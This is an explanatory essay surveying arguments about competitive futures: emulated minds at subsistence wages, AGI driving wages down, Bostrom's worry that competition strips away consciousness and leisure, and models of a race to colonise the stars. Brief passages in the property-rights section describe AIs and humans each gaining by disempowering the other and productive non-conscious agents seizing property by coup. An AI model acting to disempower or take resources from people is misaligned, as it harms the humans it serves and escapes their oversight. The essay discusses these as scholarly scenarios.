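Hanson thinks copied minds could have good lives at subsistence wages. They wouldn't be hungry or cold, because comfort in virtual reality costs little compared with running the mind itself. Most would remember agreeing to be copied, and they would love their work, since employers would have chosen them for that. Being poor would also be less humiliating if almost everyone else were poor too.

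Caplan asks why employers wouldn't use pain instead. Hanson answers that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use it today, which suggests it doesn't work well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit, but Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't, and fear motivated them effectively. Hanson doesn't think slavery would be common, because it brings little profit when free workers already earn next to nothing, but he expects thieves to steal some minds and torture them for secrets or labour. The copies' comfort seems to depend less on their wages than on whether they could refuse work, which supply and demand don't determine.

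There is a further worry that competition would go on to remove leisure, or even consciousness, if these didn't pay.

### Limits on copying

A government could restrict how many copies people make. In the lawyer example, a cap of 4,000 lawyers would keep the wage at $25,000. But a hidden copy would then earn $19,000 a year more than it needed, so everyone would have a reason to cheat. Minimum wages have the same problem, and Hanson thinks enforcing them might take draconian measures. He also expects business to move to the countries with the loosest rules, which would soon dominate the world economy. Bostrom rules out a guaranteed minimum income for minds that can copy themselves freely, because the program would go bankrupt very quickly.

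Hanson would rather tax copies than ban them. With a tax of $4,000 per copy, the lawyer would stop copying when the wage fell to $10,000, with 10,000 lawyers at work. If they were all copies, the tax would raise $40 million a year, enough to pay each of the original 1,000 human lawyers $40,000. The copies would remain at subsistence, with only $6,000 each after tax. The tax could compensate the humans who lose their jobs, but as Hanson notes in his 1994 article, it would take money from the poor to give to the relatively rich.

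A cap on the number of copies could raise their incomes if it applied everywhere and nobody could evade it. *The Age of Em* accepts this but argues that partial limits may be useless or worse, because they select for those who can get around them. According to Hanson, only forceful worldwide control over almost all reproduction would work, and he doubts that anyone will achieve it soon. He therefore predicts what will happen without such control, but doesn't show that it is impossible.

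### If other AI comes first

Hanson's scenario depends on brain emulation arriving before other AI can do most human work. Defending that order to io9, he said he had asked veteran AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability, which implied another two to four centuries at that rate. AI has since advanced far faster, and nobody has emulated a human brain, so other AI now looks likely to reach that point first.

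The wage argument still holds after this change, because it depends only on workers being cheap to copy. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies it to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can replace human workers in every task. In its model, output is *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. Wages equal the output that one more worker adds, which is *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a*−1) × *K*^*b*. If *a* is 0.6 and AI multiplies the workforce by ten while capital and technology stay the same, wages fall by about 60 percent.

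AI workers could also build factories and invent things, and if they improve technology fast enough, wages could rise for years. Epoch AI's essay argues that this can't go on forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, fixed resources such as land and energy become the limit, as land was in Malthus's theory. The essay gives a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are one forecaster's guesses, and they cover only wages, so people could still live on dividends, welfare or charity.

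Humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad relative to machines. People often point this out in reply, but it guarantees only that humans will have some work, and the pay could still be too low to buy food. If computers and farms compete for the same land, food could also become more expensive.

Much of the rest of Hanson's picture does depend on emulation. Other kinds of AI wouldn't start with the memories and attachments of a thousand gifted people, so there is less reason to assume they would enjoy their work or feel anything at all.

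## Minds that lose consciousness or joy because neither pays

Hanson's copied workers are poor, but they still have friends, memories and feelings. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asks whether competition would eliminate even these. He describes two futures in which civilisation keeps getting richer and more complex but loses what makes it worth having.

Bostrom offers both scenarios as arguments against what he calls the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, and not as predictions. On this view, evolution has produced minds, language and science, so we can trust it to keep producing good things. Bostrom thinks this record is weak evidence. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, people on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success. And even if past progress was almost inevitable, the conditions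 behind it may change. He concludes that we have no strong reason to think either that his scenarios are the default course of events or that they aren't. Calling them unlikely therefore doesn't refute him, but he also gives no probability that would tell us how much to worry.

### Two ways for a rich world to go wrong

The first scenario begins with emulated minds in a competitive economy. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as arithmetic and language, and to connect modules from different people. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and the standard spreads. An emulated accountant might then find it cheaper to rent arithmetic from a specialist firm than to run her own module. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that scans her goals and runs her life accordingly.

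Some minds would rather do these tasks themselves than hand them to modules, but they are less efficient and lose ground. In the end there may be only modules and networks of modules, some far more intelligent than any human but none of them conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be there to benefit from all the wealth. He does not object to machines as such, since he thinks a mind on silicon could matter as much as one in a brain.

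Minds could lose consciousness or joy without anyone wanting that outcome. In *ems evolve* (2017), Peter McCluskey imagines giving up a millionth of the features he cares about in exchange for twice as much of all the others. Each such trade looks worthwhile, but after enough of them it is hard to say how much of him is left. People would find it easier to refuse the loss of consciousness if it happened in one identifiable step.

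In the second scenario the workers stay conscious but have no time for anything except work. Humour, love, games and art were adaptive for our ancestors, but they may not help an emulated mind to compete. The most profitable activity might be endless, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Minds that still spend resources on worthwhile things, which Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, lose out in this scenario to minds that don't.

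In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), republished online as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom writes that owners could adjust an emulated worker's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs, and would choose whichever mood was most productive. If that is joyful eagerness, the workers could live in something like paradise, but an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might work better in most jobs. Surveys find that most people today are fairly happy, but the moods that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit emulated workers.

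McCluskey worries less, because he thinks designers could make minds that enjoy work without losing much of what he values. Hanson expects a milder version, in which emulated workers work perhaps twelve hours a day and care less about art, sex or parenting, but still fall in love and have some leisure. Making workers very contented would address only part of Bostrom's complaint, because enjoying a job doesn't replace friendship or music.

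### Extinction or a shrinking share

Fitter agents could outcompete eudaemonic ones in two ways. They could gradually take over the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents died out, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or the eudaemonic agents could survive indefinitely, perhaps without declining in number, while the fitter agents grew faster.

Suppose two groups start out equally rich. The eudaemonic group spends part of its income on enjoying life, so its wealth grows by 2 percent a year, while the other group's grows by 3 percent. After a thousand years the eudaemonic group is about 400 million times richer than at the start, but it owns only about one part in 17,000 of all wealth.

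Bostrom calls this kind of outcome a disaster because of the lost opportunity, though it hardly seems catastrophic for its members. He compares the fitter agents to a fire, consuming space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use. Being fitter doesn't make them more deserving, just as a plague wouldn't deserve to inherit the Earth because it had killed every mammal.

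Bostrom wants to protect the absolute amount that eudaemonic agents have, rather than their share. He accepts that unconscious robots could own a growing fraction of everything and still leave eudaemonic agents better off, if the robots added enough to the total. So the second outcome is a disaster only to the extent that the fitter agents take resources that eudaemonic agents would have used, rather than create new ones.

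*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) recommends deliberately making AI unconscious, using a design that no theory of consciousness could apply to. Everything of ultimate value would then remain with humans, and machines would develop as helpers rather than competitors. But machines can compete without feelings, as the modules in Bostrom's first scenario do when they displace everyone. The plan would also require conscious owners to keep control of the machines and what the machines earned.

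### Whether the work needs a conscious worker

The first scenario is possible only if unconscious minds can do the work. As Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) point out in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, natural selection acts only on what an organism does. So if consciousness evolved because it was useful, it must have let animals do something they couldn't do without it. What that is remains an open question. Bostrom's scenario requires that a machine could do the same thing without consciousness.

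Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that one such ability is dispensable. They call it experiential awareness, meaning the ability to keep track of what is happening here and now. In their example, an early mammal deciding where to put its foot on a branch imagines several moves, using the same brain circuits that process real sights and sounds. Without experiential awareness, an imagined danger could set off a real fight-or-flight response. They think a machine that lacks such reflexes could be arbitrarily intelligent without this awareness. This gives Bostrom only modest support, because they take no position on whether awareness in their sense involves feeling anything.

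By contrast, *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* describes an experiment whose results fit the idea that consciousness helps people use information flexibly. The researchers masked words to keep participants from consciously seeing them. The hidden words influenced simple decisions, and also decisions that required combining a hidden word with visible information. When a decision took a further step of reasoning, the researchers could no longer reliably detect an effect. This is evidence about human brains, however, and minds with other designs may not need the same help.

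Existing AI is more direct evidence. According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), scientists broadly agree that current systems are not conscious, but agree much less about why. If they are right, AI already does a good deal of skilled work without consciousness. Otherwise, we can't reliably tell which workers are conscious, and nobody would notice if consciousness disappeared.

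### Whether efficient minds would stay human-sized

Splitting up a mind has drawbacks too. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might have to fit the same executive module. Bostrom refers to the economics of firms. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because finding suppliers and negotiating with them is expensive, so a company does for itself whatever would cost more to buy. By the same reasoning, a mind would keep any function that was harder to explain to an outsider than to carry out. If most functions are like that, the efficient unit may be about the size of a human mind.

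Hanson expects brains to remain too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them beyond a limited set of tweaks, so emulated minds are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely. But he suggests that the era of emulations may last only a year or two, and Bostrom is concerned with the much longer run. Bostrom suspects that human-type minds may be efficient only within the limits of human neurology. If minds can copy modules at will and send large amounts of data directly to one another, the best unit might be a single module or a vast colony of them. It might also be the size of a human mind but work so differently that it feels nothing.

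### Play as a costly signal

Our ancestors spent plenty of time on seemingly useless behaviour like dancing and joking in the Pleistocene, long before modern wealth, so there may be an evolutionary reason for it. One explanation is that such behaviour works like a peacock's tail, which peahens can rely on as a sign of good genes because only a healthy bird can sustain one. If future minds also need to prove their quality, art and wit might survive as ways of doing so.

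Bostrom has three replies. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying don't need. Second, future minds might have ways to prove themselves that use fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly wouldn't need to judge it by its jokes. Third, the displays that survive might not be worth having. For example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying vast amounts of their own wealth.

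The point about auditors seems the strongest, because it applies to any display. Hanson likewise expects emulated workers to show off less than we do, partly because they know one another better. But loyalty or taste may be harder to audit than a bank balance, and displays could survive wherever audits are unreliable. Happiness may be at risk for the same reason as art. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that people may have evolved to be cheerful because it showed others that they were healthy and well liked. If cheerfulness stops being a useful signal, competition might remove it too.

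### Stopping such minds at the source

One response would be to prevent non-eudaemonic minds from arising. Copying errors would be relatively easy to prevent. Emulated minds could check each copy against the original before running it, and engineers could encrypt a self-replicating machine's instructions so that almost any random change to them would destroy the machine. But new kinds of mind can also emerge when people combine modules, add abilities, grow up or encounter new ideas. To prevent every dangerous result, a society might have to ban individuals from experimenting and never reorganise itself. Bostrom thinks such a static society would be undesirable in itself.

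Even blocking all later mutations would not be enough, because some people alive today would copy themselves many times if they could, and would happily give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He calls prevention a non-starter as a complete solution, though he would use it against specific dangers, for example by banning powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

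McCluskey suggests that authorities could tolerate such minds until they made up one or two percent of the population and then suppress them. This is plausible if their advantage is small, since they would then need hundreds of generations to become a majority. But if people lost consciousness in the act of uploading, the uploads would multiply so much faster than biological humans that McCluskey doubts anyone could stop them at that stage.

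### Why property rights may not be enough

Bostrom would rather change the incentives, for instance by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds. He gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would be enough, even though people who value art and friendship can spend their own money on them.

**Property rights may fail.** Powerful non-eudaemonic agents could seize property in a coup, steal it little by little, or lobby for laws that favour them. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to come out ahead. Even perfectly enforced property rights would protect only what somebody already owns, so they wouldn't stop non-eudaemonic agents from claiming the cosmic commons, the unowned matter and energy beyond Earth.

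Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's later book, doubts that theft is such a large risk for humans who own capital. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law, humans and AIs each do best by disempowering the other, whatever the other does. They propose letting AIs make contracts and own property, which would give both sides more to gain from peace. That might protect what eudaemonic agents already own, but it would also let their competitors grow rich legally.

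**Eudaemonic agents may change.** Suppose that in each generation one in a thousand of their offspring loses interest in everything except growth, and none changes back. Even if both types grow equally fast, only about 37 percent of the population will still be eudaemonic after 1,000 generations, and fewer than one in 20,000 after 10,000. Bostrom suggests that agents could give someone they trust, perhaps a copy of themselves, the power to reverse changes to their minds that they wouldn't have approved of beforehand. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes that older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks enforcing such contracts would be much easier and safer than trying to prove that bad values could never arise. But the contracts would last only as long as the courts enforcing them.

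**Perhaps nobody will pay for the distant future.** The survival of eudaemonic life is a public good: people who want it benefit whether or not they have paid. Suppose a million people would each pay up to $100 to guarantee it, and the total cost is $10 million. If they split the cost, each pays $10 and all of them gain. But if one person's $10 buys only a millionth of the result, it is worth a hundredth of a cent to her, and she spends the money on something else. She would still pay for her own pleasure, but not to ensure that anyone feels pleasure a million years from now.

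If property rights broke down and war followed, some eudaemonic agents might still survive, because intelligent agents can form alliances, unlike two plant or animal species competing for the same niche, where the less efficient one usually dies out. Bostrom sees no reason why the eudaemonic agents would all be on one side. Rival coalitions would bargain for support, and some eudaemonic agents could get good terms from the eventual winners. Advanced minds might also be able to commit themselves permanently, perhaps by letting others scan their motives. The eudaemonic agents in the winning coalition would then be safe from the betrayal that human allies can face after a victory.

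Bostrom considers this a dangerous way to reach safety, because many agents could die and a doomsday weapon could kill everyone. The winning alliance would in effect be a singleton, and he would rather create one without fighting a war first.

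## The race to settle the stars and the resources it uses up

Nobody owns the stars, so property law does not protect them. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what would happen to the matter and energy beyond Earth if anyone could keep whatever they reached first. He concluded that the leading settlers would eventually be those who cared mainly about staying in front, and that they would use up the best resources as they passed.

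The herdsmen in Hardin's commons go on sharing the pasture, whereas a star system in the cosmic commons would belong to whoever settled it first. Settlers would waste resources because they would be rushing to get there and would have no reason to save anything for whoever comes next.

### How a lineage stays in front

In Hanson's model, space is nearly empty, and most of the useful resources are in a few places, such as stars, which he calls oases. A probe, which he calls a seed, is a self-replicating spacecraft that lands at an oasis and grows a colony, which later builds and launches more probes.

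Each colony decides how long to stay before launching (*s*), how far its probes will fly (*x*), how fast (*v*), and how many resources to use to protect them. These choices determine how many probes it can launch (*N*), since a colony that stays longer has more resources, and faster or tougher probes need more of them. Many probes break down or hit dust on the way. If one in every *A* probes arrives, each colony has *N*/*A* daughter colonies on average.

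The time from one landing to the next is the stay plus the flight, *T* = *s* + *x*/*v*, so the lineage advances at an average speed of *x*/*T*. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) also gives this formula. Stops can slow the advance a great deal. If each probe flies ten light years at a tenth of the speed of light and then spends a century building its successor, the lineage advances at only a twentieth of the speed of light.

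The winning strategy is the one that satisfies this condition:

maximise *x*/*T*, subject to *N*/*A* ≥ 1

It is the highest average speed a lineage can keep up without dying out. Suppose that all probes fly at half the speed of light (0.5*c*), and that half of those still flying fail every 10 light years. A colony has the resources to launch 4 probes after 50 years, 1,024 after 100 and 16,384 after 200. Its growth slows as the best local resources run out.

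| Stay (years) | Probes launched | Flight (light years) | Probes that survive | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 20 | 1 | 0.22*c* |
| 100 | 1,024 | 90 | 2 | 0.32*c* |
| 100 | 1,024 | 100 | 1 | 0.33*c* |
| 100 | 1,024 | 110 | ½ | 0.34*c* |
| 200 | 16,384 | 140 | 1 | 0.29*c* |

A lineage whose probes fly 90 light years doubles its numbers every generation. Another lineage, whose probes fly 100 light years, only replaces itself, but after a million years it is about 12,000 light years ahead of the first. A lineage whose probes fly 110 light years would spread faster still but soon die out. Settlers who stay for 200 years have time to build something more impressive, but they also fall behind.

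At a stable frontier, only one probe from each colony survives on average, because if a lineage at the front had survivors to spare, some of its members could leave a little earlier or fly a little further. Their descendants would then become the new front. This process doesn't require anyone to want to win. Hanson and his co-authors make this point in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), while granting that any one civilisation may have only a tiny chance of falling into such a race.

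Frontier colonies would use a lot of resources to make their probes tougher. In the example above, 1,024 ordinary probes have to set out for one to travel 100 light years. If probes were twice as tough, so that half failed every 20 light years instead, 32 would be enough. The colony would therefore spend up to 32 times as many resources on each one. On Hanson's larger scale, a million tougher probes would do as well as a trillion ordinary ones.

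They also wouldn't leave as soon as they could. If the risk per light year is constant, colonies at the front don't launch until their own growth has begun to slow. Hanson infers that settlers with these priorities wouldn't leave our solar system in earnest until its economy had stopped accelerating.

### What the wave leaves behind

Luck varies, so most lineages eventually fall behind the front and find that others have taken the best oases. Hanson concludes that lineages still wanting to catch up would spend more on finding free oases and try poorer kinds that the leaders had ignored. Each generation would stay longer before launching and, if the probes' toughness were fixed, would launch more of them at lower speeds.

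Even with lower standards, they would skip oases that support only slow growth, because these are useless to someone trying to catch up. Some good oases would also be left unsettled, because once nearly all of them are taken, a new probe is too unlikely to find a free one to be worth sending. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning tree trunks mostly untouched.

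Hanson offered this partly to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepted less than one percent of each star's light, which seems odd if civilisations use whatever they can reach. In Hanson's model, a wave of colonisation could have passed through long ago, taken whatever supported fast growth and left the starlight. But he acknowledges that there is no puzzle if such waves hardly ever start, which seems a simpler explanation.

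The paper's title is a little misleading, because most of the commons might not burn. A star's light and much of its mass could remain for slower settlers with other priorities. Hanson considers a second wave setting out from the same place. If it moved at 79 percent of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half the volume, since 0.79³ is roughly 0.49. He says his neglect of slower waves is perhaps the most serious gap in the analysis.

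### How strong the selection would be

The model assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system. This is plausible because agreements across interstellar distances are hard to police, and on the largest scales an owner might never learn of a theft. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculated that if a civilisation expands faster than about 26 percent of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it finally occupies can never reach its home galaxy.

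It also assumes that colonies inherit their parents' strategy, that strategies vary, and that the race lasts for many generations. Technology has to stop improving, or latecomers could overtake the leaders with better ships.

Biologists have observed the same kind of selection in animals. Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, let 18 populations of bean beetles spread along rows of connected dishes for ten generations. In half the populations, they shuffled the beetles among the dishes every generation, keeping the number in each dish the same, so that the best travellers didn't breed with one another at the front. The unshuffled populations spread 8.9 percent farther on average. In cane toads, according to *Living on the Edge*, changes such as longer legs and greater endurance helped raise the speed of invasion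 fourfold.

Chance had a large effect on the beetles, however. The speeds of the unshuffled populations varied 41 times as much as those of the shuffled ones, and the two slowest populations were unshuffled. Often only one or two beetles founded the colony in the front dish, so a bad trait could take over by luck. Chance may matter less for probes that copy themselves, which are more like asexual plants than like beetles. Another experiment, using plants that reproduce asexually, found that evolution made the speed of spread less variable, perhaps because the fastest lineage took over the front.

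The evidence is less favourable to Hanson's account of the regions behind the front, which assumes that stragglers keep their ancestors' preferences. *After the games are over* reports simulations in which slower types became more common again once the front had passed. When fast movers competed poorly in crowded conditions, the slow type eventually dominated. A preference for racing could fade in the same way among settlers who no longer had a chance of winning.

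### The hardscrapple frontier

*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes this race again, with less mathematics, as a forecast for about a million years from now. In this forecast, colonists at the edge lead hard lives, with little to spare for anything that doesn't speed up their growth or travel. They are closer to wild animals or subsistence farmers than to idle gods, though Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in their lives.

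The biggest change from 1998 is that Hanson now allows for a few colonists who stay behind the frontier. A colony can leave some people and equipment behind with almost no reduction in its chances in the race, and those who remain can develop the oasis and later resettle its abandoned neighbours. Regions that would have been dead and empty become "lively and full". Since selection hardly acts on what these people do, Hanson expects their way of life to be fairly arbitrary.

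This makes the outcome much less bleak, because most of the settled volume will eventually lie far behind the frontier. The racers would still use up the resources that support fast growth and choose who stayed, but they wouldn't determine how everyone lived forever.

Hanson also assumes in this version that an occupied oasis is easy to defend. An invader has to carry everything across interstellar space, and even a moderately developed colony can resist with far fewer resources. Whoever settles an oasis first can therefore keep it indefinitely, which makes arriving first more valuable. Long-range weapons might destroy a colony, but they could not capture what it owns.

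According to the 2008 chapter, coordination could work while the economy near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, because better ships can be sent from there to overtake anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth slows and enough fast-moving settlers with different aims have left, threats and rewards from there no longer reach them in time. On this view, people who want limits on the race need to agree on them before it starts.

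Some cooperation could survive at the frontier. Hanson imagines "threads", groups of related colonies that keep outsiders away and avoid sending two probes to the same oasis. Successful threads waste less effort, so they would gradually take up more of the frontier. But they cooperate because it helps them expand, so their cooperation wouldn't restrain the race as a whole.

Hanson estimates at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. He says he is neither praising the future he describes nor warning against it.

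### The price of more speed

Hanson represents the resources needed to reach a given speed with an abstract function, but relativity sets a minimum. The kinetic energy per kilogram at speed *v* is (γ − 1)*c*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). Since a kilogram of matter contains *c*² of energy, accelerating each kilogram to that speed requires converting at least γ − 1 kilograms of matter entirely into energy.

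| Speed | Matter converted per kilogram launched | Time to travel a billion light years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9*c* | 1.3 kg | 1,111.1 million years |
| 0.99*c* | 6.1 kg | 1,010.1 million years |
| 0.999*c* | 21.4 kg | 1,001.0 million years |
| 0.9999*c* | 69.7 kg | 1,000.1 million years |

Travelling at 0.999*c* instead of 0.99*c* takes about 3.5 times the energy and saves about 9 million years over a billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Increasing the speed to 0.9999*c* multiplies the energy by another 3.3 and saves only 0.9 million more years.

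Fast probes take more resources to launch if they have to stop. A probe that brakes with a rocket has to carry fuel for it, and the launch has to accelerate that fuel as well. Even with the best rocket that physics allows, a probe launched at 0.99*c* has to weigh about 14 times as much as its payload, and at 0.999*c* about 45 times. Counting both the probe and the energy to launch it, delivering one kilogram of payload takes 1/(1 − *v*/*c*) kilograms of matter, which is 100 kg at 0.99*c* and 1,000 kg at 0.999*c*. Each extra nine in the speed takes ten times as much matter as the one before and saves about a tenth as much time. Probes that could brake against gas or magnetic fields along the way would need much less fuel.

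For one probe, the extra speed is almost certainly worth the extra matter it uses. Delivering a 500-tonne payload at 0.999*c* instead of 0.99*c* takes another 450,000 tonnes. The Sun turns about 4.3 million tonnes of matter into light every second, so it converts that much in about a tenth of a second. The faster probe lets the settlers use a star for 9 million more years, when its light would otherwise have shone into empty space, so they would choose it even if they had no rivals.

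A rival makes small gains in speed more valuable. A lone traveller who arrives a year late loses a year of starlight, but in a race, a year's delay can mean losing the entire system. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep spending energy on speed even when the time saved alone isn't worth the energy. If both go from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c*, neither gains on the other, just as when rival countries both buy weapons, although the travellers do both arrive sooner.

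Physical limits would probably stop this escalation before the resources required did. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) estimates how dust and gas would affect a fast probe. At high speed, interstellar gas hits the probe like a beam of protons. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 0.997*c*, so it could travel at 0.99*c* but not at 0.999*c*. A thin rod pointing forwards could go faster.

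Dust is worse for small probes. As a rough upper limit, Sandberg assumes that a probe can't survive an impact carrying more energy than the chemical bonds holding it together. By his formula, a 30-gram probe could survive hitting a grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram only below about 13 percent of the speed of light. To survive the same grain at 0.99*c*, a probe would need to weigh about 20 kg, and at 0.999*c* about 73 kg. Under this limit, going from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c* raises both the probe's weight and the energy needed per kilogram about 3.5-fold, so the faster launch takes about 12 times as much energy, before counting fuel for braking.

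### How much a racing civilisation would spend

Sandberg, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *Space races* partly to test Hanson's conclusion. He asks what a civilisation with mature technology would do if it wanted to settle as much of the universe as possible, as fast as possible. He assumes that the civilisation can convert matter freely into energy, and that nobody can profitably seize an occupied system, because its owners could destroy the resources first.

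A civilisation with a fixed amount of matter has to divide it between probes and the energy to launch them. If it makes a fraction *f* into probes and converts the rest to energy, the probes have a Lorentz factor of γ = 1/*f* and a speed of *c*√(1 − *f*²). Using half the matter for probes gives a speed of 0.87*c*. Sandberg also considers a launch in which probes sent throughout a huge sphere all arrive at the same time, with those bound for the edge travelling at almost the speed of light. This takes about 27 percent of the matter for probes and 73 percent for energy.

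This is a split of the launch budget, which can be small. Sandberg calculates that converting one solar system's worth of matter would be enough to send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each of the roughly 10²² stars in the reachable universe, at γ = 3.7, or about 0.96*c*. A civilisation that wanted faster probes could first gather resources nearby. The volume it needed would grow in proportion to the energy, but the radius would grow only as the cube root of the energy. Even γ = 10⁸, far beyond what dust would probably allow, would require harvesting a region only 464 times as wide as for γ = 2.

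A race between two groups could also use up few resources. If they start together and can see each other's plans, the richer group wins by sending identical probes to the same places with more energy behind them. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but its rival could copy that too. Since the poorer group can predict that it will lose, it has little reason to use much of its resources on the race.

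*3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that a small head start in building a swarm of solar collectors might leave one group with about five times its rival's energy after 36 years, because the collectors could supply the energy to build more collectors. The paper treats an open race for the stars as a failure of earlier stages of competition, because such a race would lead to conflict and squandered resources.

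A group can also lose the race by rushing. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 percent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and takes 240 years. Its poorer rival would take 361 years if it did the same. Instead the rival settles nearby systems, gathers their resources, and then launches a much faster probe, which arrives 214 years after the start. The rival wins only if it gathers for between 7 and 40 years.

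Waiting for better technology can make sense for the same reason. Over a billion light years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the speed by even a billionth of the speed of light. Rational competitors might therefore all wait until their technology stopped improving. But waiting would favour the richer group, so a poorer one might be tempted to launch early and in secret.

Sandberg concludes that his results don't support the view that settling space will waste significant resources, with two exceptions. The first is a very dangerous route, where the number of probes needed for one to survive rises exponentially with distance and could use up any supply of resources. The second is when everyone has reached the top speed. Extra energy then gives no advantage, but each extra probe is still another chance to land first.

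His disagreement with Hanson is partly about how far a probe can travel. Hanson's settlers make short hops, so there are many generations for selection to act on, and in 2008 he explicitly assumed that no probe could reliably cross a million light years in one voyage. Sandberg's probes cross such distances in one or a few jumps, and a civilisation that reached every galaxy in a single launch would leave selection very little to work with. (Carl Shulman has a different reply to Hanson, which is that settlers with other values could expand just as fast and act on those values later.)

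Fast expansion can still dominate even over few generations if many civilisations compete. In the model in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), the fastest expanders tend to take over the universe even if they appear much less often than slow ones. But this result doesn't imply that they use up much of the resources in the territory they take.

Sandberg thinks there should be limits on what settlers do. Most of the value of cosmic resources may lie in using them in the very distant future, and he says using them too early could reduce that value by a factor of 10³⁰. If settlers lose contact before they have good rules, nobody can stop later conflicts from causing that kind of waste.

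### Whether more spending would keep buying more territory

Groups racing to settle the stars might spend much of a star's energy on faster or more numerous probes. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) says it is "pretty unclear how significant this waste would be". The research organisation isn't sure that anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to use it this way, but it takes the risk seriously enough to propose rules against racing. It thinks that in the worst case, a race could destroy much of the future's value and favour "locust" settlers, who want only to acquire and consume.

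In a standard economic model of contests, several equally strong groups want the same territory, and each gets a share in proportion to what it spends. With two groups, each spends a quarter of what the territory is worth, so together they use up half its value. With ten groups, the total rises to 90 percent. No group can do better by spending less on its own, but all would be better off if they had agreed on equal shares at the start.

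This result holds only if using more resources keeps winning more territory. It would if each probe were another chance to claim territory and a colony had the resources to keep launching them. But if settlers can collect only starlight, their star's output limits how much energy they can use. All the light the Sun emits in 1,000 years carries the energy of less than a ten-billionth of its mass. That would still be enough to deliver more than two trillion 500-tonne payloads at 0.99*c*, several for every star in our galaxy. Settlers who waited to collect much more would risk arriving too late.

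That cap disappears if, as Sandberg assumes, a civilisation can freely convert matter into energy. A colony could then use up a large part of its system before launching, provided the conversion was quick. Nobody knows whether conversion on that scale is possible. The sceptical answer looks more likely if colonies run on starlight, while Hanson's fear is more plausible if they can turn whole planets or stars into fuel.

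## Settlers who keep their values and act on them later

Even if only the fastest settlers can stay at the front, they could still care about things other than speed. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about AI and the long-term future, argued that settlers with much better aims could expand almost exactly as fast if they waited until the race was over to pursue them.

Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible, and their colonies contain little happiness, or more suffering than happiness. The Eudaimonians would soon fall behind if they stopped to build a good society at every star. But they could behave like Locusts until their probes had arrived at the most distant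 reachable galaxies, and only then start using their resources to make people happy.

### What it costs to carry a purpose

A probe has to navigate, repair itself and build factories, so it needs an AI, star maps and a large technical library. Shulman thinks these could take up many exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and that instructions to eventually create happy lives might add only a billionth to that. The data would also be a small part of the probe's weight compared with the engines and machinery. He guesses that the instructions would slow the Eudaimonians by about one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years behind, less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light.

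These figures are guesses, but data can weigh very little. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that all the data a probe's AI needs would weigh no more than a few grams.

In Shulman's example, arriving four days later makes little difference because each civilisation has a lead on its own side. If their home stars are 10 light years apart, the Eudaimonians start out closer to half of the distant galaxies, mostly by several light years. Falling 0.01 light years behind would therefore lose them only the galaxies that are almost equally far from both. After 10 billion light years, they would still arrive first in 49.95 percent of directions, instead of 50. Four days could matter if both civilisations launched from the same planet and the first to arrive kept everything.

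The Locusts would keep the other half. Shulman claims only that an even split without waste could be half as good as a universe belonging entirely to the Eudaimonians.

### A race that has to end

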